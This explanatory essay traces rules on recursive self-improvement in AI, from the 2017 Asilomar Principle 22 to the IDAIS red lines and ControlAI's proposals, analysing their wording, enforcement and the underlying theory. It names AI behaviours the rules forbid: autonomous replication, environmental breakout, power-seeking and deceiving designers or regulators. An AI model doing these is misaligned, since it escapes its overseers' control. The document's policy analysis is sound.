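# From controls to prohibition: rules for self-improving AI since the 2017 Asilomar principle

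## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system helps make a more capable AI system, which then does the same, and so on. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed by statisticians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. It has become a policy issue because AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones. In 2017 the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, said that self-improving systems must be under strict safety and control measures. From 2024 on, several statements by scientists and campaigners said instead that nobody should build such systems, either at all or without human consent.

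### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
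3. So this machine can design better machines than people can, and therefore better machines than itself (since people designed it).
4. Its successors can do the same, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Most quotations omit this condition, which Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

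The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later restated the argument as numbered premises in *The Singularity* and qualified each one with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disaster, disinclination and active prevention, which would include a law against self-improving AI. So a person can accept every step of Good's reasoning and still think the explosion is avoidable.

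Step 4 has a gap, though. If each machine improves on the last by a smaller margin, the sequence can go on forever without getting very far. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) focuses on how much further intelligence a system gains by investing its intelligence in improving itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k more. If k is below one, the reaction dies out; if it is slightly above one, the reaction grows steadily; and if it is far above one, the reaction explodes. The delay between rounds also matters. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because some of the neutrons came late. Had the prompt neutrons (those released immediately) reached that figure alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky argued that AI would follow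 the explosive case. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving the system ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, explains Bostrom's "crossover", the point after which the system's own work is the main driver of its improvement. Bostrom thought that the passage from human level to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would probably take between minutes and years. *Superintelligence 6* judges his case for this too weak.

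The two sides disagree about how R changes in Bostrom's fraction, dI/dt = O/R. If effort rises with intelligence as O = aI + b, where aI is the system's own contribution and b is that of outside researchers, and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, noted that R may also rise, for example as R = cI + d, because the easy discoveries come first. The rate of growth then approaches a/c, so intelligence eventually grows linearly. Benthall also argued that a machine cannot get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself, and that it eventually needs faster hardware and better data from outside.

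That second objection is a good one against a program improving itself in isolation, but it has less force against an AI company, which routinely supplies its models with chips and data. How much the supply of hardware slows the loop is still disputed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a loop that runs on better software alone, with the amount of hardware held constant. If that can work, a shortage of chips offers little protection. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that physical work, such as manufacturing better chips, cannot speed up without limit and will dampen the process, and adds that the dynamics are poorly understood.

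### How a company makes a model, and which parts AI can do

Good pictured one machine designing another. Today the process is more collective, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a whole research operation, meaning the AI models that do research and everything needed to generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors.

Developers create modern AI models through deep learning instead of writing them line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers pass very large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. People, or now AI systems, write the program that makes these adjustments. The model's abilities are stored in the resulting weights.

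The work starts with collecting and filtering data. Models can produce some of this data themselves. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, treat training on self-generated data as routine. The next step is writing code to prepare the data, run the training and coordinate thousands of chips. AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps, can write much of this code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models had written more than 80% of the company's newly merged code as of May 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also lists writing low-level code for the chips among the jobs that agents already do.

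Training runs also need monitoring because they can fail. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting. After training, developers test what the model can do and how it behaves. AI systems can grade other AI systems, but how well this works depends on the subject. Chen and colleagues rank the available checks from formal verifiers, such as a program that confirms a mathematical proof, down to a model's assessment of its own work. They observe that self-improvement is strongest where the check is strongest.

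People have kept the largest role in the remaining step, deciding what to try next. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that a large gap remains in choosing goals: which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

Put in order of how much people have handed over, the possibilities make a scale of five stages.

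| Stage | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human coding with AI suggestions | Suggest snippets of code and answer questions | Write the code and run everything |
| 2. AI agents write most code | Write, test and repair code towards a stated goal | Set the goals, review the code, design and run the experiments |
| 3. AI runs experiments that humans choose | Set up experiments, carry them out and analyse the results | Choose each experiment and judge what it means |
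| 4. AI chooses the experiments | Propose hypotheses and decide what to test next | Set the overall aim and the measure of success, approve the successor |
| 5. Closed loop | Set the aims, then design, train and evaluate the successor | Nothing |

Anthropic has described one small, contained case of stage 4. In April 2026 it published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic still relied on people to set direction in its ordinary work, so a developer can be at several stages at once. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about an openly released model for mathematics and search, uses a similar five-level scale and finds that autonomy varies so much between tasks that assigning one level to the whole workflow is misleading. Its top level begins when the AI identifies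 research objectives itself and no longer works only within human ones, which is roughly the step from stage 4 to stage 5 here.

A higher stage does not necessarily mean faster progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that AI can assist AI research, that better AI makes the assistance better, and that the research process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. The first can be true without the other two. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses "closure" to describe how well AI contributions carry through into the next system. A loop can have high closure with many people still in it if they test and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, while a very autonomous agent can have almost no effect on the next model if its results keep failing the tests.

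Different documents use "recursive self-improvement" for different stages. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously (stage 5), and says it has not reached that point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses it more loosely, for a system that improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. *From AGI to ASI* sets an even lower bar and says that weak loops, with humans in them, are arguably at work already. The meaning of "closed loop" also varies. Chen and colleagues apply it to any system that generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review, even when what it improves is much smaller than a successor model.

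The survey also distinguishes between improving a system against a fixed outside standard, which nearly all the papers it covers study, and letting the system change the standard as well. It identifies the second kind as the main safety concern but found few examples of it. The survey covers published papers, however, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that choose what to publish. The definition matters to anyone drafting a rule, because a ban on recursive self-improvement would forbid something no company says it has if the term is read narrowly, and much of AI companies' daily work if it is read broadly.

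### Improving and copying

Many of the documents that restrict self-improvement also restrict autonomous replication in the same clause. Autonomous replication here means that an AI system makes working copies of itself without human help, for instance by installing itself on computers that its developer does not control. A copy is exactly as capable as the original, so replication alone does not improve a system. Self-improvement also does not require autonomous replication, since a closed loop could run entirely inside one company's data centre, with the company keeping track of every copy.

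Self-replication and self-improvement pose different dangers. Copies that spread without permission are hard to find and switch off, even if they aren't very capable. Self-improvement is a concern even if the system doesn't spread, because safeguards designed and tested for one model may not work for a much more capable successor. A rule against only one of these would therefore leave the other legal.

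Recursive self-improvement and replication overlap in one case. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, notes that training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it. A company that has trained one automated researcher can therefore run many copies of it immediately, and all of them can work on the next model. This could speed up self-improvement considerably. But if the company's staff start the copies, the replication is not autonomous, so a clause that forbids only autonomous replication would not prevent it.

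### Four kinds of rule

Governments can regulate self-improving AI in much the same ways as a strong painkiller. The mildest option is controls, which keep an activity legal as long as safeguards are in place. Doctors may prescribe the painkiller, for example, but pharmacists must keep it locked up and inspectors count the stock. For AI, a control might allow a developer to let its systems choose experiments (stage 4) provided that outside experts have tested those systems and staff can halt the work at any time. Controls often depend on a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop.

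A prohibition with a consent exception bans an activity by default. Nobody may give the drug to a patient unless the patient agrees. In AI, no system would be allowed to train its own successor unless humans had explicitly approved it. Under a moratorium, the regulator takes the drug off the market until a safety trial is complete. Similarly, a government might forbid everything beyond stage 3 until a given year, or until independent scientists agree that they can control the result. Anthropic, which says it would like the world to have the option of a pause, says a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The Institute for Security and Technology finds no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause.

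Under a flat ban, nobody may make the drug, even with precautions and approval. A flat ban applied to AI would forbid anyone from building a system that designs and trains its own successor, no matter how good the safeguards are or who approves it.

These categories will be harder to tell apart in practice. Much depends on what counts as consent. If an engineer can consent by approving a training run that nobody involved fully understands, the prohibition is little more than a weak control. If consent requires the agreement of every major government, the exception may never apply, and the rule is effectively a total ban. The end condition of a moratorium raises a similar problem. If it requires proof of safety, the moratorium could last indefinitely, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like.

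## What did the 2017 Asilomar principle ask for?

Principle 22 asked for controls on self-improving AI but did not prohibit building it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, published the principle in January 2017 as one of 23 from a conference at Asilomar, California. The rule covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" if this "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". According to the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

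### The wording

The words "designed to" make the rule depend on the developer's intent. That fit how people pictured self-improvement at the time. In 2017, the technology news site Gizmodo described it as an AI continually improving its own source code, and nobody would write such a program by accident. The wording fits today's AI companies less well. Anthropic offers Claude for all sorts of work, and Claude also writes most of the company's new code. Such a company could truthfully claim that it never designed any single model to improve itself, even if its research as a whole relies more and more on its own models. Whether Principle 22 covers such a company depends on whether "AI system" means the model or the whole operation around it, which the text doesn't specify.

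Principle 22 says "self-improve or self-replicate", so either is enough to require strict controls. A system that improves itself needs those controls even if somebody approved each step. On this one point, the principle is tougher than a prohibition that human approval can lift.

The next condition is that quality or quantity could increase "rapidly", a word for which the drafters gave no figure. "Quality" presumably refers to self-improvement and "quantity" to copying. A self-improving system might never meet this condition if Benthall is right that discoveries get harder and growth ends up linear, but it certainly would if Yudkowsky is right about the chain reaction. Because of the word "could", someone applying the rule doesn't have to decide between them. While the theory is this unsettled, it's easy to argue that rapid growth is possible for almost any self-improving system.

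The self-improvement principle is one of only three of the 23 that use "must" (the other two concern privacy and catastrophic risks). Nineteen use "should", so the wording is strong by the document's standards. But anyone who writes rules for self-improving systems assumes that some will exist. The institute itself chose stricter wording in 2026.

The phrase "strict safety and control measures" has no definition at all. The text contains no test, no capability threshold and no point at which work has to stop, and it doesn't name anyone who has to impose the measures or check them. A developer who keeps the system on an isolated computer could claim to be following Principle 22, and so could a government that licenses every training run. (AI companies later filled part of this gap with thresholds of their own.)

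### The principles around it

Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus. Principle 21 requires people to plan for and mitigate the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 23 calls for superintelligence to be developed only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not just a single country or company. The principles don't predict whether AI will reach superintelligence, and Principle 23 doesn't address whether anyone should build it.

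In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) preferred Principle 22 to Principle 21 because efforts proportionate to a risk can still fail. But they objected that Principle 22 allows research on "strong" AI (AI that can learn generally and develop on its own) to continue under controls, and that the drafters never considered an absolute ban. They wanted a public debate about whether to forbid strong AI altogether, and binding international rules "including prohibitions or moratoria". They conceded that someone would probably ignore even an enforceable ban to gain an advantage.

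The idea of prohibition was in print six years before the statements of 2024. Bartosch and colleagues based it on the precautionary principle, not on any observation of AI systems doing AI research. They took this principle of European Union law to mean that authorities should act against a grave possible harm before anyone can say exactly how likely it is.

They were less convincing about Principle 19, which they read as a way of avoiding absolute "red lines". Someone can decline to forecast a ceiling on AI capabilities and still draw a red line, and not knowing where the ceiling is seems like a decent reason to draw one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who signed the principles, read Principle 19 in roughly this way. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), he compared AI safety to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case by default,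 and recommended preparing for AI that becomes as capable as it possibly can.

### How the 90% rule shaped the text

The institute compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI from existing reports on its opportunities and threats. It reduced these to a set of principles, surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list and proposed new principles, better wordings and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. The institute then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of them.

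Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by a blogger who attended, describes a lunch session at which very clever people argued over what the blogger considered mostly "generic platitudes". Some rolled their eyes at the project, while others got very emotionally invested. The blogger heard that people at a few tables nearly came to blows.

Under a 90% rule, eleven people in a room of a hundred can block any sentence they dislike. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 30 want to forbid self-improving AI, 50 want governments to license it, and 20 think the subject is science fiction. A ban would get 30 votes, and licensing would get at most 80, even if everyone who wants a ban settled for it. Both fall short of 90. But "strict safety and control measures" might get nearly all hundred votes. People who want a ban can take "strict" to mean strict enough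 to stop anyone building such AI, and sceptics can vote for the measures because they expect them never to apply.

The rule therefore favours sentences that people with different plans can all accept. The result is good evidence that the attendees thought self-improving AI needed special care, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted done, and it doesn't show that they considered a ban and rejected it. The organisers welcomed some of the vagueness. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways", though he was talking about Principle 1, which calls for "beneficial intelligence".

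No earlier draft of Principle 22 appears to be public, and neither does any record of a stronger version that fell short of 90% support. The conference discouraged people from reporting who said what, and the Future of Life Institute posted talks only if the speaker approved. Principle 22 also got little discussion afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to about a dozen follow-up articles on topics such as privacy, income inequality and the arms race, but none has a title about recursive self-improvement.

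Bartosch and colleagues' deeper objection to the 90% rule was that it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If only 89% support a proposed restriction, developers carry on without it. They argued that under the precautionary principle, developing or using the technology should need 90% approval instead. That would be a terrible rule for everything, since eleven people in a hundred could block a harmless medical tool, but it is more reasonable for something that might kill everyone. They were also right that a supermajority rule isn't neutral, because it protects whatever happens when people fail to agree, which in 2017 was unrestricted development.

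### The 1975 model

Biologists held a famous meeting at Asilomar in 1975 to set limits on their own work, as the technology news site GeekWire noted in 2017. Blue and Hogan (2024) retell that episode in *Getting democracy wrong* and argue that the institute took it as a model.

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed to insert genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Scientists soon began to worry about what organisms made with such spliced, or recombinant, DNA might do. In 1974 a committee chaired by Berg published an open letter asking for a halt to recombinant DNA research until people understood the hazards better. This led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar to work out how to lift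 it. They recommended that research go ahead with physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

Besides setting controls, the biologists banned some experiments outright, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning genes for toxins, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Slate Star Codex's report. This reader thought the bans had only delayed harmless science. Another replied that the bans were sensible given how little anyone knew in 1975, and that hindsight makes caution look sillier than it was.

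The 2017 conference kept the 1975 meeting's location, its use of invited experts and the idea that scientists should write the rules for their own field, but it had no moratorium. In 1975 the biologists had to agree on safeguards before they could resume their experiments, which gave them a strong reason to be specific. AI research continued during and after the 2017 conference, so leaving "strict" undefined didn't delay anyone's work, though there was no self-improving AI to pause at the time. The institute did call for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but not until March 2023.

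There was already good reason to doubt that the model would transfer to AI. Blue and Hogan describe a workshop in 2000, attended by many organisers of the original meetings, which concluded that the approach no longer worked even for biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and scientists had too much money at stake to police themselves credibly. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions had to take the lead early, and that once corporate scientists dominated a field it would be too late. AI was arguably past that point by 2017. Aguirre told Gizmodo that much of the real progress had come from companies such as Google DeepMind, IBM and Facebook.

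### Who signed, and who objected

More than 800 people, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, had signed the principles by the time GeekWire reported on them. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) also lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Google's Jeff Dean as signatories, and says that research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. The fullest count is in a resolution introduced in California's legislature in June 2023 and reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023). It gives 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, for a total of 5,720, which matches the figure on the institute's own page.

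The list includes people at several of the companies best placed to build self-improving AI. But they signed all 23 principles at once, so a signature is weak evidence of what someone thought of Principle 22. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed despite being bothered by Principle 19. Weld agreed with it as written, but thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which would be "a distraction" from nearer problems such as job losses or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people. It seems very unlikely that Weld signed for the sake of Principle 22.

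Bill Hibbard, who had written on the safety and ethics of AI, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), Hibbard argued that advanced AI will act in ways too complex and subtle for people to notice, so the public can only know how it affects them if developers disclose what each system is for and how it works. Principles 7 and 8 require explanations only when AI causes harm or takes part in a court's decision. Otherwise, the principles depend on trusting "technology elites" to follow them and resolve their ambiguities reasonably. To the objection that openness would help bad actors, Hibbard replied that they lack data more than algorithms, and that governments could detect advanced systems by their heavy use of processors, network capacity and electricity.

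Hibbard didn't discuss Principle 22, but this criticism applies more strongly to it than to most of the other principles. If a company doesn't have to disclose that it is running a self-improving system, outsiders cannot tell whether it has any controls or how strict they are.

Blue and Hogan go further and treat the principles mainly as publicity. They argue that the process promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority), kept the public out of the discussion, and strengthened the industry's hold on AI governance. They overstate some of this. They describe the conference as focused on doomsday speculation, yet only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues, and the rest cover topics such as privacy, court decisions and autonomous weapons. They also claim that much of the conference was about circumventing regulation,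 but one of the sessions they cite was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

Their point about setting an agenda is stronger, and Slate Star Codex, a sympathetic source, supports it. It called the conference partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research, with an afternoon on superintelligence placed between more respectable topics. They are also right that the public had no part in the drafting. Whatever the organisers intended, a company could endorse Principle 22's call for strict controls on self-improving AI without having to adopt any.

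### Did it bind anyone?

Principle 22 was never legally binding. Gizmodo observed in 2017 that the principles had no provision for enforcement or updates, and that developers could violate them without consequences.

The Asilomar principles came closest to law in California, where the state legislature finished adopting ACR 215 on 30 August 2018. The resolution, by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley, endorsed all 23 principles, and nobody in either house voted against it. But a resolution of this kind only expresses the legislature's support, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

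Five years later another assembly member, Hoover, introduced ACR 96, which was almost identical. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 23 August. It got no further, and CalMatters lists it as failed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as enacted in November 2024, but the legislative history shows no Senate vote. No organisation had registered support or opposition before the Assembly committee's hearing, which suggests that nobody expected it to change much.

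The legislators don't seem to have had self-improving AI in mind. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of ACR 96, suggests using the principles for policies on facial recognition, licence plate readers and social media algorithms. It also says that the resolution does not specifically address the threat of extinction, although Principle 21, which the analysis quotes in full, mentions existential risks.

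Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, told Gizmodo that norms are powerful even without legal punishment, and gave the example of landmines. The United States had not signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, but Lin said it complied anyway because breaking such a strong norm would harm it politically and economically. This is a reasonable defence of voluntary principles in general, but it works less well for Principle 22, because the landmine norm forbids a specific act and other countries can see when somebody breaks it. A company accused of breaking Principle 22 could reply that it considered its own measures strict, and nobody could use the text to prove it wrong.

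## What do the later documents forbid?

Most of the later documents forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and only a few forbid AI-driven improvement altogether. The difference often depends on a word or two, such as "approval" or "autonomous". Scientists and campaigners wrote all of these texts, and none is binding.

Suppose a manager at an AI company gives written approval for an agent to control a large computing cluster over a weekend. The agent decides what kind of successor to build, then designs, trains and tests it without human help. The run is a closed loop, even though a manager approved it beforehand. Principle 22 would permit it if the company took "strict safety and control measures".

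### Beijing, March 2024: approval and assistance

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. Participants already wanted red lines, and wanted governments to require the shutdown of any system that crossed one, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

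Participants in the second IDAIS dialogue met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and agreed on five red lines. The first in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", says that AI systems should not be "able to" copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The other four concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators.

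The sentence about new systems closes a gap in Principle 22, which left it unclear whether a company has a self-improving system if its models build the next model. Under the Beijing wording, an AI that trains a separate successor counts, even if no model ever rewrites itself. The rule doesn't cover training a smaller and weaker model. The Beijing wording also omits Principle 22's terms "designed to" and "rapidly", so the rule applies whatever the developer intended and however fast the system improves.

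The exception is narrow because it requires both approval and assistance. The weekend run has approval but no assistance, so the Beijing clause forbids it. No closed loop can qualify, since a loop that people help with isn't closed. The statement doesn't define how much help is enough. It makes more sense to read "assistance" as help with the research itself than to count the manager's supply of chips and electricity, because people supply the hardware for every AI system and the requirement would then exclude nothing. On the five-stage scale, a company at stage 3, where people choose the experiments, clearly passes. Stage 4 is harder to judge, because people approve the successor but the AI decides what to try.

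The phrase "able to" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, a system crosses the line as soon as it could copy or improve itself without asking, while on a loose reading it must actually do so. The deception line favours the loose reading, since it forbids systems to mislead people about their "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines, which would be an odd phrase if having the capability already counted as crossing. But the power-seeking line supports the strict reading, because it forbids systems to "take actions" and the drafters could have used similar wording here. The strict reading would be easier to enforce, because a laboratory can test for an ability before anything has gone wrong.

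The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement. They include Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), as well as Russell and the philosopher Toby Ord. Several came from Chinese industry, including Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is listed.

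The signatories looked to governments for enforcement and wanted countries to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. National regulators would then adopt matching rules, and a country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the standard. Developers would have to show convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the lines. The statement has no expiry date and no condition for lifting the prohibition. The signatories called the list of lines "non-exhaustive" and planned to add to it.

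People who retold the clause often changed it. The organisers' own announcement, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes a call to prohibit the *development* of systems that can autonomously replicate or improve, and leaves out the exception. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes almost the same description, in brackets, in its copy of a later IDAIS statement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, weakened the clause instead. They quote it as requiring only "explicit human approval" and omit assistance, so their version would allow the weekend run.

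Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The participants were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all of them favoured measures to increase transparency. The interviewers had defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments if crossed. So the researchers disagreed even about a fairly mild version of the idea, in which crossing the line calls for a reaction and may not be illegal. (The sample isn't representative: Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations.)

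### Venice, September 2024: the developer has to prove it

The third dialogue, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, kept the Beijing clause and added a requirement for developers. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), developers of the most advanced systems "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that what they develop or deploy will not cross "red lines such as those defined" in Beijing. The words "such as" let a government choose somewhat different lines.

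The procedure has several steps:

1. Regulators set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. For a model above them, the developer submits a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.
4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records.
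5. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model, and automatic checks shut it down if it operates outside the conditions that the safety case assumed.

In practice, a developer would experience this as a system of controls, but the tests serve a different purpose. Under ordinary controls, a developer who passes the tests may go ahead with the dangerous activity. Under the Venice procedure, passing shows that the developer's model won't carry out that activity, such as a weekend run, and doesn't give the developer permission for it. The exception for human approval and assistance still applies, because the Venice signatories adopted the Beijing lines without rewriting them.

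The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Bartosch and colleagues had wanted in 2018. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer hasn't met the requirement.

Its weak point is that the signatories wanted the safety case before a developer *deploys* a model above the thresholds, and said only that states "could" require experts to approve it before further training. That may be enough for most dangers, but a model that does AI research can be useful to its developer without being sold. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. If "deploying" means releasing to customers, a company could run a closed loop in its own data centre before anyone asked for the safety case. The more general duty to show that the lines will not be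 crossed does cover development, but the statement is much vaguer about what that would involve.

The Venice signatories include Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator. Sam Bowman of Anthropic also signed, so someone at a leading American AI company has endorsed the Beijing clause, at least by reference. The statement includes no provision for lifting the red lines. It would also have an international body set standards and, over time, verify that countries enforce them. As in Beijing, a country that falls short could lose access to markets.

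### ControlAI's two strengths of rule

In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, international institutions keep rivalry between states from undermining those measures. Phase 2 is about building powerful AI that stays under human control.

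One of the conditions for Phase 0 is that no AI improves another AI. This goes much further than the Beijing clause because it has no exception for approval or assistance and applies whether or not the resulting AI is as capable as the system that made it. ControlAI limited the policy to "found systems", its term for AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by humans, but these include practically all of today's leading models. ControlAI wants Phase 0 to hold for 20 years, without setting that as an expiry date for the prohibition.

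According to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the group went on to write policy briefs for individual countries as part of a 2025 campaign to persuade legislators. A brief from the campaign, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. It contains two different rules on self-improvement, about a page apart.

The summary of the regulator's powers includes prohibiting "unauthorised replication, environmental breakout, and autonomous self-improvement". The more detailed list of prohibited capabilities has an entry headed "No AIs Improving AIs", under which AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". The entry adds that this applies "particularly" to systems that people did not write directly.

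The summary forbids the weekend run, because nobody helps the agent, but it allows a company's engineers to use AI agents to write training code (stage 2), because the engineers still direct the work. The detailed list applies even when people direct the work. It covers an agent that writes training code for the next model, and a model that produces training data or grades another model's answers, because each is helping to develop another AI system. Taken literally, the list would outlaw the way Anthropic now works. "Particularly" doesn't narrow the list, because the word only marks some cases as worse than others.

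The detailed rule is also narrower than the summary in one respect. It covers "other" AI systems, so it misses a program that rewrites itself, which is what most people in 2017 had in mind. On a generous reading, ControlAI wanted both rules and split them between the two lists, but the brief presents the detailed list as an explanation of the prohibitions. A legislator who agreed to ban "autonomous self-improvement" might not expect this to include a ban on AI coding assistants at AI companies.

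ControlAI addresses authorisation elsewhere but not in its entry on AIs improving AIs, which suggests that it did not mean to leave room for human approval. The summary forbids only "unauthorised" replication, and the detailed entry on environmental breakout (an AI getting out of the computers assigned to it) forbids access to outside systems "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers the extent unsafe. The entry on AIs improving AIs uses "should not", while the entries on breakout and superintelligence use "must not", but the same penalties apply to all three.

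The penalties are the toughest in any of these texts. The regulator could take away a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) or to build applications on a licensed model. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 of these operations per second would also need one. The prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. The proposal combines controls with prohibitions, so a company with a valid licence to train a model could still commit an offence by letting another AI help.

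The brief also forbids superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in "general tasks", a broader definition than most documents use. A board would set the key thresholds and could order shutdowns. ControlAI describes the system as flexible, but the brief sets no condition for the regulator to lift the rule on AIs improving AIs.

### Did later dialogues keep the Beijing clause?

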